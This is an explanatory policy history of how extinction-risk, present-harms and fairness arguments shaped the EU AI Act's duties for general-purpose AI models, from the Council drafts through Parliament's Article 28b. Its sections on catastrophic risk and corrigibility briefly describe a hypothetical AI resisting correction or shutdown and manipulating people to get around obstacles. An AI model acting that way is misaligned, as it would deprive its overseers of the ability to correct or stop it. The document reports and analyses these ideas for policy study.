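# Catastrophic-risk arguments in the negotiation of EU obligations for general-purpose AI models, 2023 to 2026

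## How the AI Act was made and why general-purpose models did not fit it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, calls it the first comprehensive legal framework for AI in the world. Most of its rules depend on what people use an AI system for, such as hiring or policing, an approach known as use-based regulation. One chapter instead places duties on the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can competently do many distinct tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. These model-level duties bind the developer however the model is later used, and they are heavier for the most capable models.

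The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the national governments negotiated the chapter in 2023, the year in which prominent researchers and company heads warned in public that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Those warnings were one of several possible influences on it. They rest on a catastrophic-risk argument, that an AI model could do harm so large or irreversible that even a low or unknown probability justifies duties on its developer. Another argument for regulating the same models was the present-harms argument, that rules should address damage AI already does, such as discrimination. A third was fairness between the firms that develop models and the firms that build on them. ChatGPT's sudden success also put pressure on legislators, while industrial policy mostly favoured lighter rules. The proposals made before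 2023 help to separate these influences.

### How the EU makes a law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend the proposal and have to agree on the same wording (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). In Parliament, a member called the rapporteur drafts the position and leads the negotiations. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, shared this role for the AI Act. In the Council, the presidency passes to a different government every six months, and the government holding it writes the compromise texts that the others discuss. Once Parliament and Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues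 to settle on one text.

### A law about uses

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reprinted the Commission's examples. The highest level was banned and included social scoring by governments, in which an authority rates how trustworthy citizens are and treats them worse for it. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs was high-risk, so its maker would have to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and check the product against the rules before selling it. Chatbots were limited-risk, and the main duty was to tell people that they were dealing with a machine. The proposal had only voluntary codes for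 everything else, such as spam filters.

A system's "intended purpose" determined its class. The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), the governments' later negotiating position, defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the Commission took much of its wording from ordinary product safety law. The concept suits that law because a product such as a lift has a well-known use, so an inspector can judge whether it is safe.

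Suppose a company trains a text model on a large part of the public internet and rents out access to it, with no particular use in mind. A small software firm rents the model, adapts it and sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is high-risk, so the small firm has to show that the data behind it are sound and that its rankings are accurate. But the firm has never seen most of those data and cannot retrain the model. The developer could do both, but its model has no intended purpose and therefore no risk class. If a recipe website rents the same model for a chatbot, the only duty is to tell visitors that they are talking to a machine. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) likewise says that general-purpose AI is hard to assign to a risk category because, by definition, it has no specific purpose.

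Vendors could also exploit the gap deliberately. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out in 2021 that the ban on manipulative AI depended on the vendor's intention. A vendor could sell a general-purpose system, leave the customer to configure it for manipulation, and deny having intended it.

### Three Council texts before the warnings

The governments first proposed leaving general-purpose AI out. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), drafted under Slovenia's presidency late that year, added an Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems". (The 2021 and 2022 drafts use "system" even for a bare pre-trained model; a separate legal category for models came in 2023.) Under Article 52a, putting such a system on the market did not by itself trigger any duties. Whoever used it for a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated product, became the provider and took on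 the provider's duties. In the hiring example, that is the small firm. The developer was expected only to cooperate "as appropriate", and this appeared only in a recital. Recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, and they guide interpretation but create no duties themselves.

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed this. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. If customers might use a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, its developer would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data quality, documentation and cybersecurity. Those requirements refer throughout to a system's intended purpose, which general-purpose systems lack, so the French drafters added a rule that "intended purpose" should be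 interpreted, for these systems, as possible use as a high-risk system.

Small and medium-sized companies were exempt. A larger developer could avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Developers would assess their own compliance, with no outside inspector. The French presidency said these rules would divide responsibility fairly among the companies that contribute to an AI product.

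The Czech presidency finished the Council's position in the second half of 2022. It kept the French structure and extended it to all the high-risk requirements, but none would apply until the Commission adopted an implementing act (detailed rules made under an existing law, with the member states voting in a committee) specifying how each requirement should work for general-purpose AI. The Commission would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to do this. In the *General approach*, the Council said the delay was needed for a consultation and an impact assessment, and that the member states would keep the final say.

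The governments' permanent representatives in Brussels approved this text unanimously on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers adopted it on 6 December without reopening it.

### Who wanted general-purpose AI in the Act, and who did not

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, was one of the advocates of inclusion. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, its position paper of May 2022, called for more than France proposed and already included model-level duties. Every developer of a general-purpose system would have to assess foreseeable misuse, look regularly for new risks and register the system in an EU database, whether or not anyone planned a high-risk use. An outside body would check the system before it went on sale.

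The Institute gave practical reasons in the paper. Hundreds of applications may depend on one system, so a single flaw can affect all of them. Its example was an anti-Muslim bias that researchers had found in one model and that could turn up in news articles and teaching materials. The Institute also argued that small European firms would otherwise carry the legal burden for systems that large American or Chinese companies had designed. It came closest to the warnings of 2023 when it remarked that such systems surprise even their developers, as when GPT-3, OpenAI's text model from 2020, unexpectedly learned to write simple programs. But the harms it listed were extremist content, bias, leaked personal data and a chatbot that had advised suicide, and it did not mention extinction.

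The paper also charted the training compute of well-known systems. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. It grows with the size of the model and the amount of training data, and regulators find it convenient because a developer can estimate it before testing what the model can do. The Institute did not propose a legal threshold based on training compute in 2022, but the compromise of December 2023 added one to the Act.

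The Institute's own worries may well have gone further than its lobbying paper, since such papers contain the reasons their readers are likely to accept. But its allies included groups that worked mainly on civil rights. On 25 October 2022 the Future of Life Institute (2022) published a letter with nine other organisations, among them Access Now, European Digital Rights and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They wanted to protect people from manipulative, biased or discriminatory systems. They argued, in the passage reproduced in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), that developers and deployers should share the duties according to their control and resources, because a failure in the underlying system would carry over into everything built on it.

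Most of the organised opposition came from the software industry. Schyns documented it in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), written for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. The work draws partly on papers released under freedom of information rules. Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the requirements would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice. Microsoft argued that a developer who does not know the purpose of a tool cannot comply with any of the high-risk rules. The US government made much the same case in a non-paper, an unofficial position paper that governments circulate. Ten software associations also objected that the French text would burden open-source developers whether or not they sold anything (Open Future, *BSA publishes open letter on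 GPAI*, 2022).

The main disagreement was over whether a developer can assess a model's risks without knowing how it will be used, a question that does not depend on any view about catastrophic risk. Microsoft's point has some force, because nobody can measure how accurately a model ranks job applicants before there is a ranking tool to test. But the Future of Life Institute reasonably answered that under product safety law manufacturers are already expected to consider foreseeable uses, and that the developer is in the best position to foresee them. Some properties, such as bias learned from the training data or weak security, also belong to the model before anyone adapts it.

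Companies and governments also disagreed among themselves. According to Schyns, the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, advised its members against signing the software associations' letter, because excluding general-purpose AI from the law would leave the compliance work to small firms. The Commission at first saw no need even to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated", but changed its mind in 2022. Minutes of a Council meeting on 17 May 2022 show that some governments welcomed the French text while others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the law.

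Parliament was just as divided. Greens and Left members wanted to treat every system with indeterminate uses as high-risk. The liberal Renew group wanted the original developers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the conservative ECR group proposed the Slovenian exemption almost word for word. Parliament had still not settled the matter by February 2023. Later that year it agreed on Article 28b, its own set of rules for foundation models. That term then meant roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models.

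Schyns sees the Council's decision to wait for an implementing act as a win for the large technology companies. The documents show heavy lobbying, but Schyns concedes that the secrecy of Council negotiations makes its effect hard to establish. The German industry association Bitkom (2022) also disliked the outcome, and objected to leaving such a central question to the Commission. Lobbying may well have contributed to the delay, but the Council probably also waited because governments disagreed and nobody had yet worked out what the requirements would mean for a model without a specific purpose.

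Gstrein and colleagues write that ChatGPT's popularity, an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, surprised EU legislators and set off a debate about specific laws for such systems. It certainly made the issue more pressing, but the Council had by then been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year. The extinction warnings came later, so they cannot explain why the debate began, though they might explain why the most powerful models received special treatment. None of the three Council texts made a developer's duties depend on how capable its system was.

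### Timeline

The dates of the votes and negotiations from 2023 onwards follow the Council of the EU (2024) and Gstrein and colleagues.

- **21 April 2021:** The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **29 November 2021:** The Slovenian presidency proposes to exempt general-purpose AI.
- **13 May 2022:** The French presidency proposes duties for its developers.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
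- **6 December 2022:** The Council adopts its general approach.
- **March to May 2023:** Researchers and company heads publish open letters on the dangers of advanced AI, including extinction.
- **14 June 2023:** Parliament adopts its position, with Article 28b. The trilogues begin the same day.
- **8 December 2023:** The negotiators reach a political agreement.
- **13 March and 21 May 2024:** Parliament, by 523 votes to 46, and then the Council approve the final text.
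- **12 July 2024:** The EU publishes the Act in its Official Journal.
- **2 February 2025:** The first bans take effect.
- **July 2025:** The Commission publishes the Code of Practice, a voluntary document with which model providers can show that they meet their duties.
- **2 August 2025:** The duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains the power to fine the providers of these models. The Act was originally due to apply in full on this date, but an amendment of 2026, the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

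## The open letters of 2023 and the reply from Members of the European Parliament

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said that all the main developers should take part, that outsiders should be able to verify this, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write common safety rules for advanced AI.

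The Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when the Institute asked them to sign, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total eventually passed 31,000.

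The letter raised concerns well beyond extinction, a word it does not use. The signatories asked whether people should automate even fulfilling jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood the media with propaganda. They also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated content, independent audits and liability for harm.

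The second statement, the *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center hoped that a short text would make such worries easier to voice and show how many experts shared them. Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, later quoted the sentence to the European Parliament.

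Neither statement proposed any wording for the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute did not mention the Act in its letter and made its detailed requests in separate papers, such as the one of May 2022 and a set of recommendations for the trilogues in July 2023. The Center for AI Safety asked for a "global priority" but named no measures, so even people who opposed particular rules could easily sign its sentence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it. Three weeks later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on documents showing that his company had tried to weaken the Act. According to PYMNTS's summary of that report, OpenAI had successfully argued that its general-purpose systems did not belong in the high-risk category. Altman may still have been sincere, since someone can fear future models and think that GPT-3 does not need the same paperwork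 as hiring software, but his signature is little evidence of which duties he would have accepted.

### From extinction risk to duties on developers

The Center's sentence states a conclusion, and its signatories gave their reasons elsewhere. The first reason is the size of the possible harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI might cause human extinction. First, people could cause it by using AI or through an accident with AI, for example when making a new pathogen. Second, an AI far more capable than people could pursue goals that conflict with human survival and resist every attempt to change or stop it. The second would be an extreme case of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI model.

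Nobody knows how likely either outcome is. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2023) wrote that many experts thought superhuman AI could arrive within a few years, though it could also take decades. He argued that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention because the harm could be so large. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial against talk of AI doomsday, expresses the same principle in its title, that the larger the possible harm, the lower the bar for taking the risk seriously.

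This is expected-value reasoning. If a rule lowers the probability of a disaster by *d*, and the disaster would kill *L* people, then the rule saves *d* × *L* lives on average. With a world population of eight billion, a rule that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, before counting future generations. A rule can therefore be very valuable even if the disaster will almost certainly never happen.

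The weakness is that nobody can measure *d* for a proposed rule, and with a large enough *L* the same calculation would justify almost any precaution against almost any imaginable disaster. So it matters whether there is evidence that the probability is more than tiny, and in 2023 that evidence was mostly expert opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI reached human level. But experts disagreed widely. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagree so much that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. They treat this as a reason for more caution, because it suggests that people are poor at judging the risk they would have to manage.

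Waiting for proof is especially dangerous when the harm is irreversible. In *Artificial intelligence* (June 2023), Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for industry, illustrated the usual way of regulating by comparing AI with the arrival of cars. He said that accidents had prompted society to write road safety rules, and that this was not the time "to press the pause button". Society can learn from car accidents because it survives every crash, but with an AI that could cause extinction, humanity would probably get only one chance, as Swoboda and colleagues put it. Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that scientists should not make claims they cannot support, but that decision-makers should take precautions under uncertainty.

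Someone could accept all of this and still oppose duties on developers of general-purpose models, preferring that governments fund safety research, restrict access to dangerous pathogens, or add more uses to the Act's high-risk list. The case for model-level duties also depends on the premise that the danger comes from what a model can do, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

There are reasons to believe that regulating only the uses of AI would not prevent either route to extinction, misuse or loss of control. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI system built to design medicines could also generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. A person who wants such a weapon will not register a high-risk use or check the quality of the training data, so a law that regulates uses mostly binds people who pose no such threat. The developer can test the model for this ability and decide whether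 to release it. The danger from loss of control could begin during training or internal testing, before the model has customers whose use could be regulated. This is why the Future of Life Institute wanted to pause training but not the use of products already on the market.

Critics of the premise reply that a capability is harmless without the means to act on it. In the version of this argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, an AI would need electricity, factories and access to weapons to threaten humanity, and people could withhold these or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligent AI could get around such obstacles, for instance by manipulating people. That answer assumes an AI far beyond anything on the market in 2023, so it supports duties that grow with a model's capabilities better than it supports the same duties for every foundation model.

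Such duties require some way to measure capability. In its answers to questions about the letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote that most researchers saw training compute as a good proxy for how powerful a model would be, so a pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold.

### The case from present harms

The Institute's letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, in a footnote. Three days after the letter came out, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) called its talk of "powerful digital minds" hype that distracted from the harm companies were already doing. The statement listed the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It added that describing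 AI as a mind hides the responsibility of the people who build it. Margaret Mitchell, one of the statement's four authors, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

Gebru and her three co-authors overstated their criticism when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The signatories had mentioned propaganda and asked for liability and watermarks, and the four critics also supported watermarks. But the letter's main demand, a pause on future models, would not have helped the people whom existing models were hurting. Gebru and her co-authors wanted a law that would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for what their products generate.

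Two weeks later, some of the same people applied this reasoning to the AI Act. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI, led a policy brief with the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, and others. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Kak, Myers West and colleagues, 2023), whose release Tech Policy Press covered on 13 April, argued that the Act should cover the developers of general-purpose models because these models "carry inherent risks". The models had produced hate speech against minorities and memorised phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. Like the Future of Life Institute in 2022, Kak and colleagues warned that such flaws carry over into every product that uses the model.

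The brief also attacked the Council's exemption for developers who rule out high-risk uses in their instructions. Kak and colleagues compared such disclaimers with online privacy notices, which usually fail to inform anyone, and expected them to leave all the liability with smaller firms downstream. They wanted a definition broad enough to include, for example, statistical models that can be adapted to allocate welfare benefits. They also warned against writing narrow tests into the law, because researchers had not yet agreed on how to evaluate these models.

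The present-harms and catastrophic-risk arguments both support model-level duties because both assume that some dangers are in the model before anyone chooses a use for it. But they most naturally lead to different duties. Memorised medical records are a reason to document and clean the training data of every widely used model, including less capable ones. The possibility that a model could help someone build a weapon is a reason to test for that ability and to focus on the few most capable models. A general duty on developers is therefore weak evidence of which argument persuaded the legislators, though its details can be better evidence.

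The two groups also overlapped. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, signed the AI Now brief six weeks before his organisation released its statement on extinction. Several researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, also signed the brief. The Future of Life Institute answered its critics that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges" and pointed to its earlier support for the AI Act. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which the institute had cited in its letter, argued that the political and social damage from existing AI could make other existential risks worse.

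Critics such as Gebru could reply that attention is limited even if the two goals are compatible. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, while others read headlines about immediate harms, headlines about benefits, or no headlines. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect was of borderline significance and a larger experiment did not reproduce it.

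These participants were members of the public reading five headlines, and legislators with a few weeks to finish a law face a harder trade-off. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding and regulatory attention. Swoboda and colleagues also find the distraction claim largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs may exist. Their political examples are mostly American, and co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.

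*AI Safety* (2024), which is critical of the AI safety movement, claims that enthusiasm for AI safety moved the Act's language away from harm to people. Its evidence is a December 2023 press release in which Parliament wrote of ensuring that AI "is safe". But the same sentence mentions fundamental rights and democracy, and a press release is poor evidence of what a law contains. The view that present harms matter more had support at the top of the Commission. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition chief, told the BBC that discrimination was a more pressing concern than extinction.

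### What the twelve MEPs wrote

On 17 April 2023, four days after the AI Now brief, the twelve Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who were writing Parliament's version of the Act published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. The signatories were both rapporteurs, Tudorache and Benifei; eight shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for their political groups; and two members who had drafted other committees' opinions. They came from five groups, ranging from the Greens to the conservative ECR.

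The MEPs began by saying that powerful AI had improved very quickly over the past year and was now available to the public, which had made them "pause and reflect" on their work. They wrote that the Act was a tool for specific high-risk uses and needed additional rules for powerful general-purpose systems, because these could be adapted to so many purposes. The Council had been arguing about this problem since 2021.

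The MEPs turned to the Future of Life Institute only after this. They shared "some of the concerns" in its letter but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", without specifying which concerns or statements they meant. They said they nevertheless agreed with the letter's "core message", which they described as the need for "significant political attention". That was a generous reading, since the Institute's main request had been a six-month pause, which the MEPs did not support.

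The MEPs made one promise about the law, which was to write rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act. They also asked companies to be more open with regulators, and called on von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit on principles for controlling very powerful AI. Britain held such a summit in November. The MEPs did not mention extinction. They came closest to the catastrophic-risk argument when they warned that inaction could widen the gap between the development of AI and "our ability to steer it", and when they urged companies to keep control of the AI they were building.

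The letter shows that Parliament's negotiators knew of the Institute's warning, took part of it seriously and were willing to mention it in public alongside their plans for foundation models, but it does not prove that those plans came from the warning. In February, Tudorache had told Reuters that the Act would not cover generative AI in depth, and that he was "more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator". But by 14 March, two weeks before the Institute released its letter, he and Benifei, the rapporteurs, had changed their minds and presented draft duties for general-purpose AI. The next day, Meyer (2023), in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*, listed these duties as outside audits of a system's performance, predictability and safety, a record of the risks that the developer could not reduce, and checks for bias in the training data.

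ChatGPT explains that change better. Coulter and Mukherjee, in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, interviewed four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. They traced the calls for regulation to the popularity of ChatGPT and similar products, and wrote that the Institute's letter added to the pressure. The letter may well have helped the MEPs to agree. They settled the new rules in 11 days in April, and Tudorache was "positively surprised" at how easily the groups came together. But by then everyone involved had also spent months watching ChatGPT spread, so the interviews cannot separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's.

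The wording of the MEPs' letter may show the Institute's influence. In March the rapporteurs had defined general-purpose AI by its broad training data and its adaptability. In April the MEPs used the phrase "very powerful" seven times, counting the title, and the Institute had also wanted limits based on power. But the MEPs did not say how to measure power, and they promised rules for foundation models in general, with no stricter rules for the most powerful ones.

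On the day the letter came out, Tudorache and Benifei also proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Coulter and Mukherjee report that the proposal won cross-party support. It was unrelated to extinction risk and addressed a complaint that artists and picture agencies were already making in public and in court.

In September 2023, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* that the EU had "strengthened its draft AI law" since the letter. The draft was strengthened after the letter, but the Institute had an interest in suggesting a connection and offered no evidence of one. The Center for AI Safety's statement had even less opportunity to affect Parliament's draft. MEPs had agreed on their rules for foundation models by 27 April, and their committees were due to vote on 11 May, almost three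 weeks before the statement appeared.

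## Article 28b: Parliament's rules for foundation models

Article 28b contained the rules that the twelve MEPs had promised in their April letter. It was the first provision in any draft of the AI Act to impose model-level duties. Parliament adopted it on 14 June 2023, almost three months after the pause letter and two weeks after the statement on extinction.

### From a high-risk label to a separate article

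In early 2023, the two rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, first tried to fit ChatGPT into the Act's existing categories. They proposed classifying as high-risk any AI system that could write complex texts without human oversight. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". He had a point, since a program that drafts birthday invitations would have had to meet the same requirements as one that ranks job applicants.

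Voss wanted rules for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). In an April interview with Mangin, a reporter for the news agency Agence Europe, he said that it needed a specific approach, either within the AI Act or outside it. Parliament chose to write that approach into the Act.

Volpicelli (2023), in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*, reported on 7 March that the chatbot was forcing EU lawmakers to rethink their plans for regulating AI. Two German members had given speeches in Parliament drafted by ChatGPT to show why AI needed rules. A week after the article appeared, the rapporteurs presented their first duties for general-purpose AI. The committees had planned to vote on 26 April, but the negotiators postponed the vote because of ChatGPT and similar systems (Agence Europe, *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*).

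The groups reached their political deal on 27 April. It created a new category, the foundation model. The draft, as quoted by the law firm blog Inside Privacy, defined this as a model that was trained on broad data at scale, produced general output and could be adapted to a wide range of distinct tasks. The rules therefore covered GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT, OpenAI's product built on it. Foundation models had their own list of duties and were not classed as high-risk by default. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, told Coulter and Mukherjee that people inside and outside Parliament had called for ChatGPT to be banned or labelled high-risk. She called the compromise "innovation-friendly" because it set requirements for transparency and quality instead.

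Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the loss of the high-risk label to lobbying. MEPs registered 277 meetings about AI between January and mid-October 2023, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that Microsoft staff had asked her for voluntary commitments in place of mandatory rules. The timing is consistent with the lobbying explanation, but companies would also have asked for more meetings because the rapporteurs had proposed rules that affected them. Lobbying may have helped to remove the label, but it cannot explain why Parliament still wrote binding duties instead of accepting the voluntary commitments Microsoft wanted.

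Some civil rights groups thought these duties were too weak. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights complained that Parliament's rules now covered foundation models only to a limited extent, and much less broadly than in its earlier work on general-purpose systems.

The two lead committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The full Parliament approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Both votes covered Parliament's entire position on the AI Act, of which Article 28b was a small part.

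### The duties one by one

The version of Article 28b that Parliament adopted, published on EUR-Lex, applied to every foundation model, including those that developers gave away under open-source licences, and developers had to comply before releasing a model. It had neither of the exceptions in the French presidency's 2022 text, which exempted small companies and let larger ones avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses. The version the committees voted on set fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, as Agence Europe reported in *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*.

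The first duty was to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers had to do this before and throughout development, and document any risks they could not reduce.

This duty could have covered catastrophes, since they are risks to health and safety. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the developer would have had to respond. Loss of control is a harder case, because experts disagreed in 2023 about whether anyone could foresee it. The duty applied during development, when some researchers thought the danger could begin. But Parliament did not mention extinction or mass casualties, or set a level of remaining risk at which a developer would have to stop. Someone who thought even a small chance of extinction was unacceptable would probably have wanted such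 a limit.

The second duty required developers to use only datasets they had checked for suitable sources and possible bias. It came from the rules for high-risk systems and addressed the present-harms argument.

The wording of the third duty most resembles that of AI safety research. It required a foundation model to have appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout its lifecycle. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a model produces a particular output. The word could have come from the debate about catastrophic risk, where researchers who fear that an AI might hide its aims want to inspect its reasoning, or from the debate about automated decisions that have to be explained, such as a bank's refusal of a loan.

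Corrigibility is a more distinctive term. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, used it to describe an AI system that lets its developers correct it or shut it down. They worried about losing control of a capable AI, which might resist because it could not achieve its current goals if someone switched it off or changed those goals. The word was rare outside AI safety research in 2023, so someone involved in the drafting had probably read that research or spoken to people who had.

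Article 28b did not define corrigibility, however, and a court might have read it as the ability to repair ordinary faults such as biased answers. The idea that people should be able to stop an AI was also older than the warnings of 2023. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission wanted those who oversee a high-risk system to be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button.

Developers had to use extensive testing and methods such as evaluation with independent experts to show that their models had these qualities. This requirement was weaker than the outside audits the rapporteurs had proposed in March, because the experts were now only an example of a suitable method. Parliament explained in a recital that methods for outside auditing were still being developed and that few people had the necessary expertise. In the meantime, it relied largely on developers' own tests, including red-teaming, in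 which people try to make a model misbehave.

The remaining general duties had little to do with catastrophe:

- Developers had to reduce the energy and other resources that their models used, and build them so that people could measure that use. The duty to follow energy standards would start only once those standards existed.
- They had to write technical documentation and clear instructions for the firms that built on the model, and keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years.
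- They needed a quality management system, meaning internal procedures for complying with the article and recording how they had done so.
- They had to register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative AI had three additional duties. They had to tell people that they were dealing with a machine, build in safeguards against illegal content without restricting free expression, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The summary requirement was a compromise. Coulter and Mukherjee report that Voss had wanted companies to ask rights holders for permission before using their work, but that the other negotiators rejected this as too restrictive.

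Parliament justified Article 28b mainly by fairness between firms. In recital 60g it cited the complexity and "unexpected impact" of foundation models, downstream firms' lack of control over a model's development, and the resulting imbalance of power. It wanted "a fair sharing of responsibilities". Article 28a, which cancelled unfair contract terms that a large supplier had imposed on a small company, had a similar aim. Parliament came closest to a catastrophic-risk argument when it mentioned, in the same recital, great uncertainty about how foundation models would evolve.

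Recitals don't reliably show what legislators privately believe. A member who feared extinction could have accepted a text about fairness because it would win more votes. Even the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, praised Parliament's text in July 2023 for dividing responsibilities clearly and giving small European firms information about the systems they build on. But the duties fit the stated reasons well, because a downstream firm needs documentation, instructions and data checks to meet its own obligations.

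A developer's duties under Parliament's Article 28b did not depend on how capable its foundation model was. Elsewhere in the text, Parliament asked a new AI Office to set thresholds for "large training runs" and keep a record of the known ones. This was the closest the text came to the pause letter, which had asked regulators to track large computing facilities. But carrying out such a training run would not have added to a developer's duties under Article 28b.

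### Could developers comply?

While Parliament was still drafting, LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, warned in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* that a single set of rules could make open-source work on foundation models difficult or impossible in Europe. LAION argued that large companies could afford to comply but universities and volunteers might not, so Europe would come to depend on a few foreign firms. The letter's supporters included ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers; the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies; and Robin Rombach, who co-developed the image generator Stable Diffusion.

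LAION also argued that open models are safer because outsiders can examine the model and its data, find flaws and develop remedies. Whether this is right depends partly on the harm. Openness can help researchers discover a hidden bias, but it helps less if a model could assist someone in building a weapon, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. For the same reason, it is hard to see how the developer of an open model could keep it corrigible throughout its lifecycle.

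LAION accepted that some systems are more dangerous than others. It asked for rules proportionate to actual risk, with lighter treatment for small and specialised models. It also wanted the EU to build public supercomputers where researchers could test the highest-risk systems under strict security.

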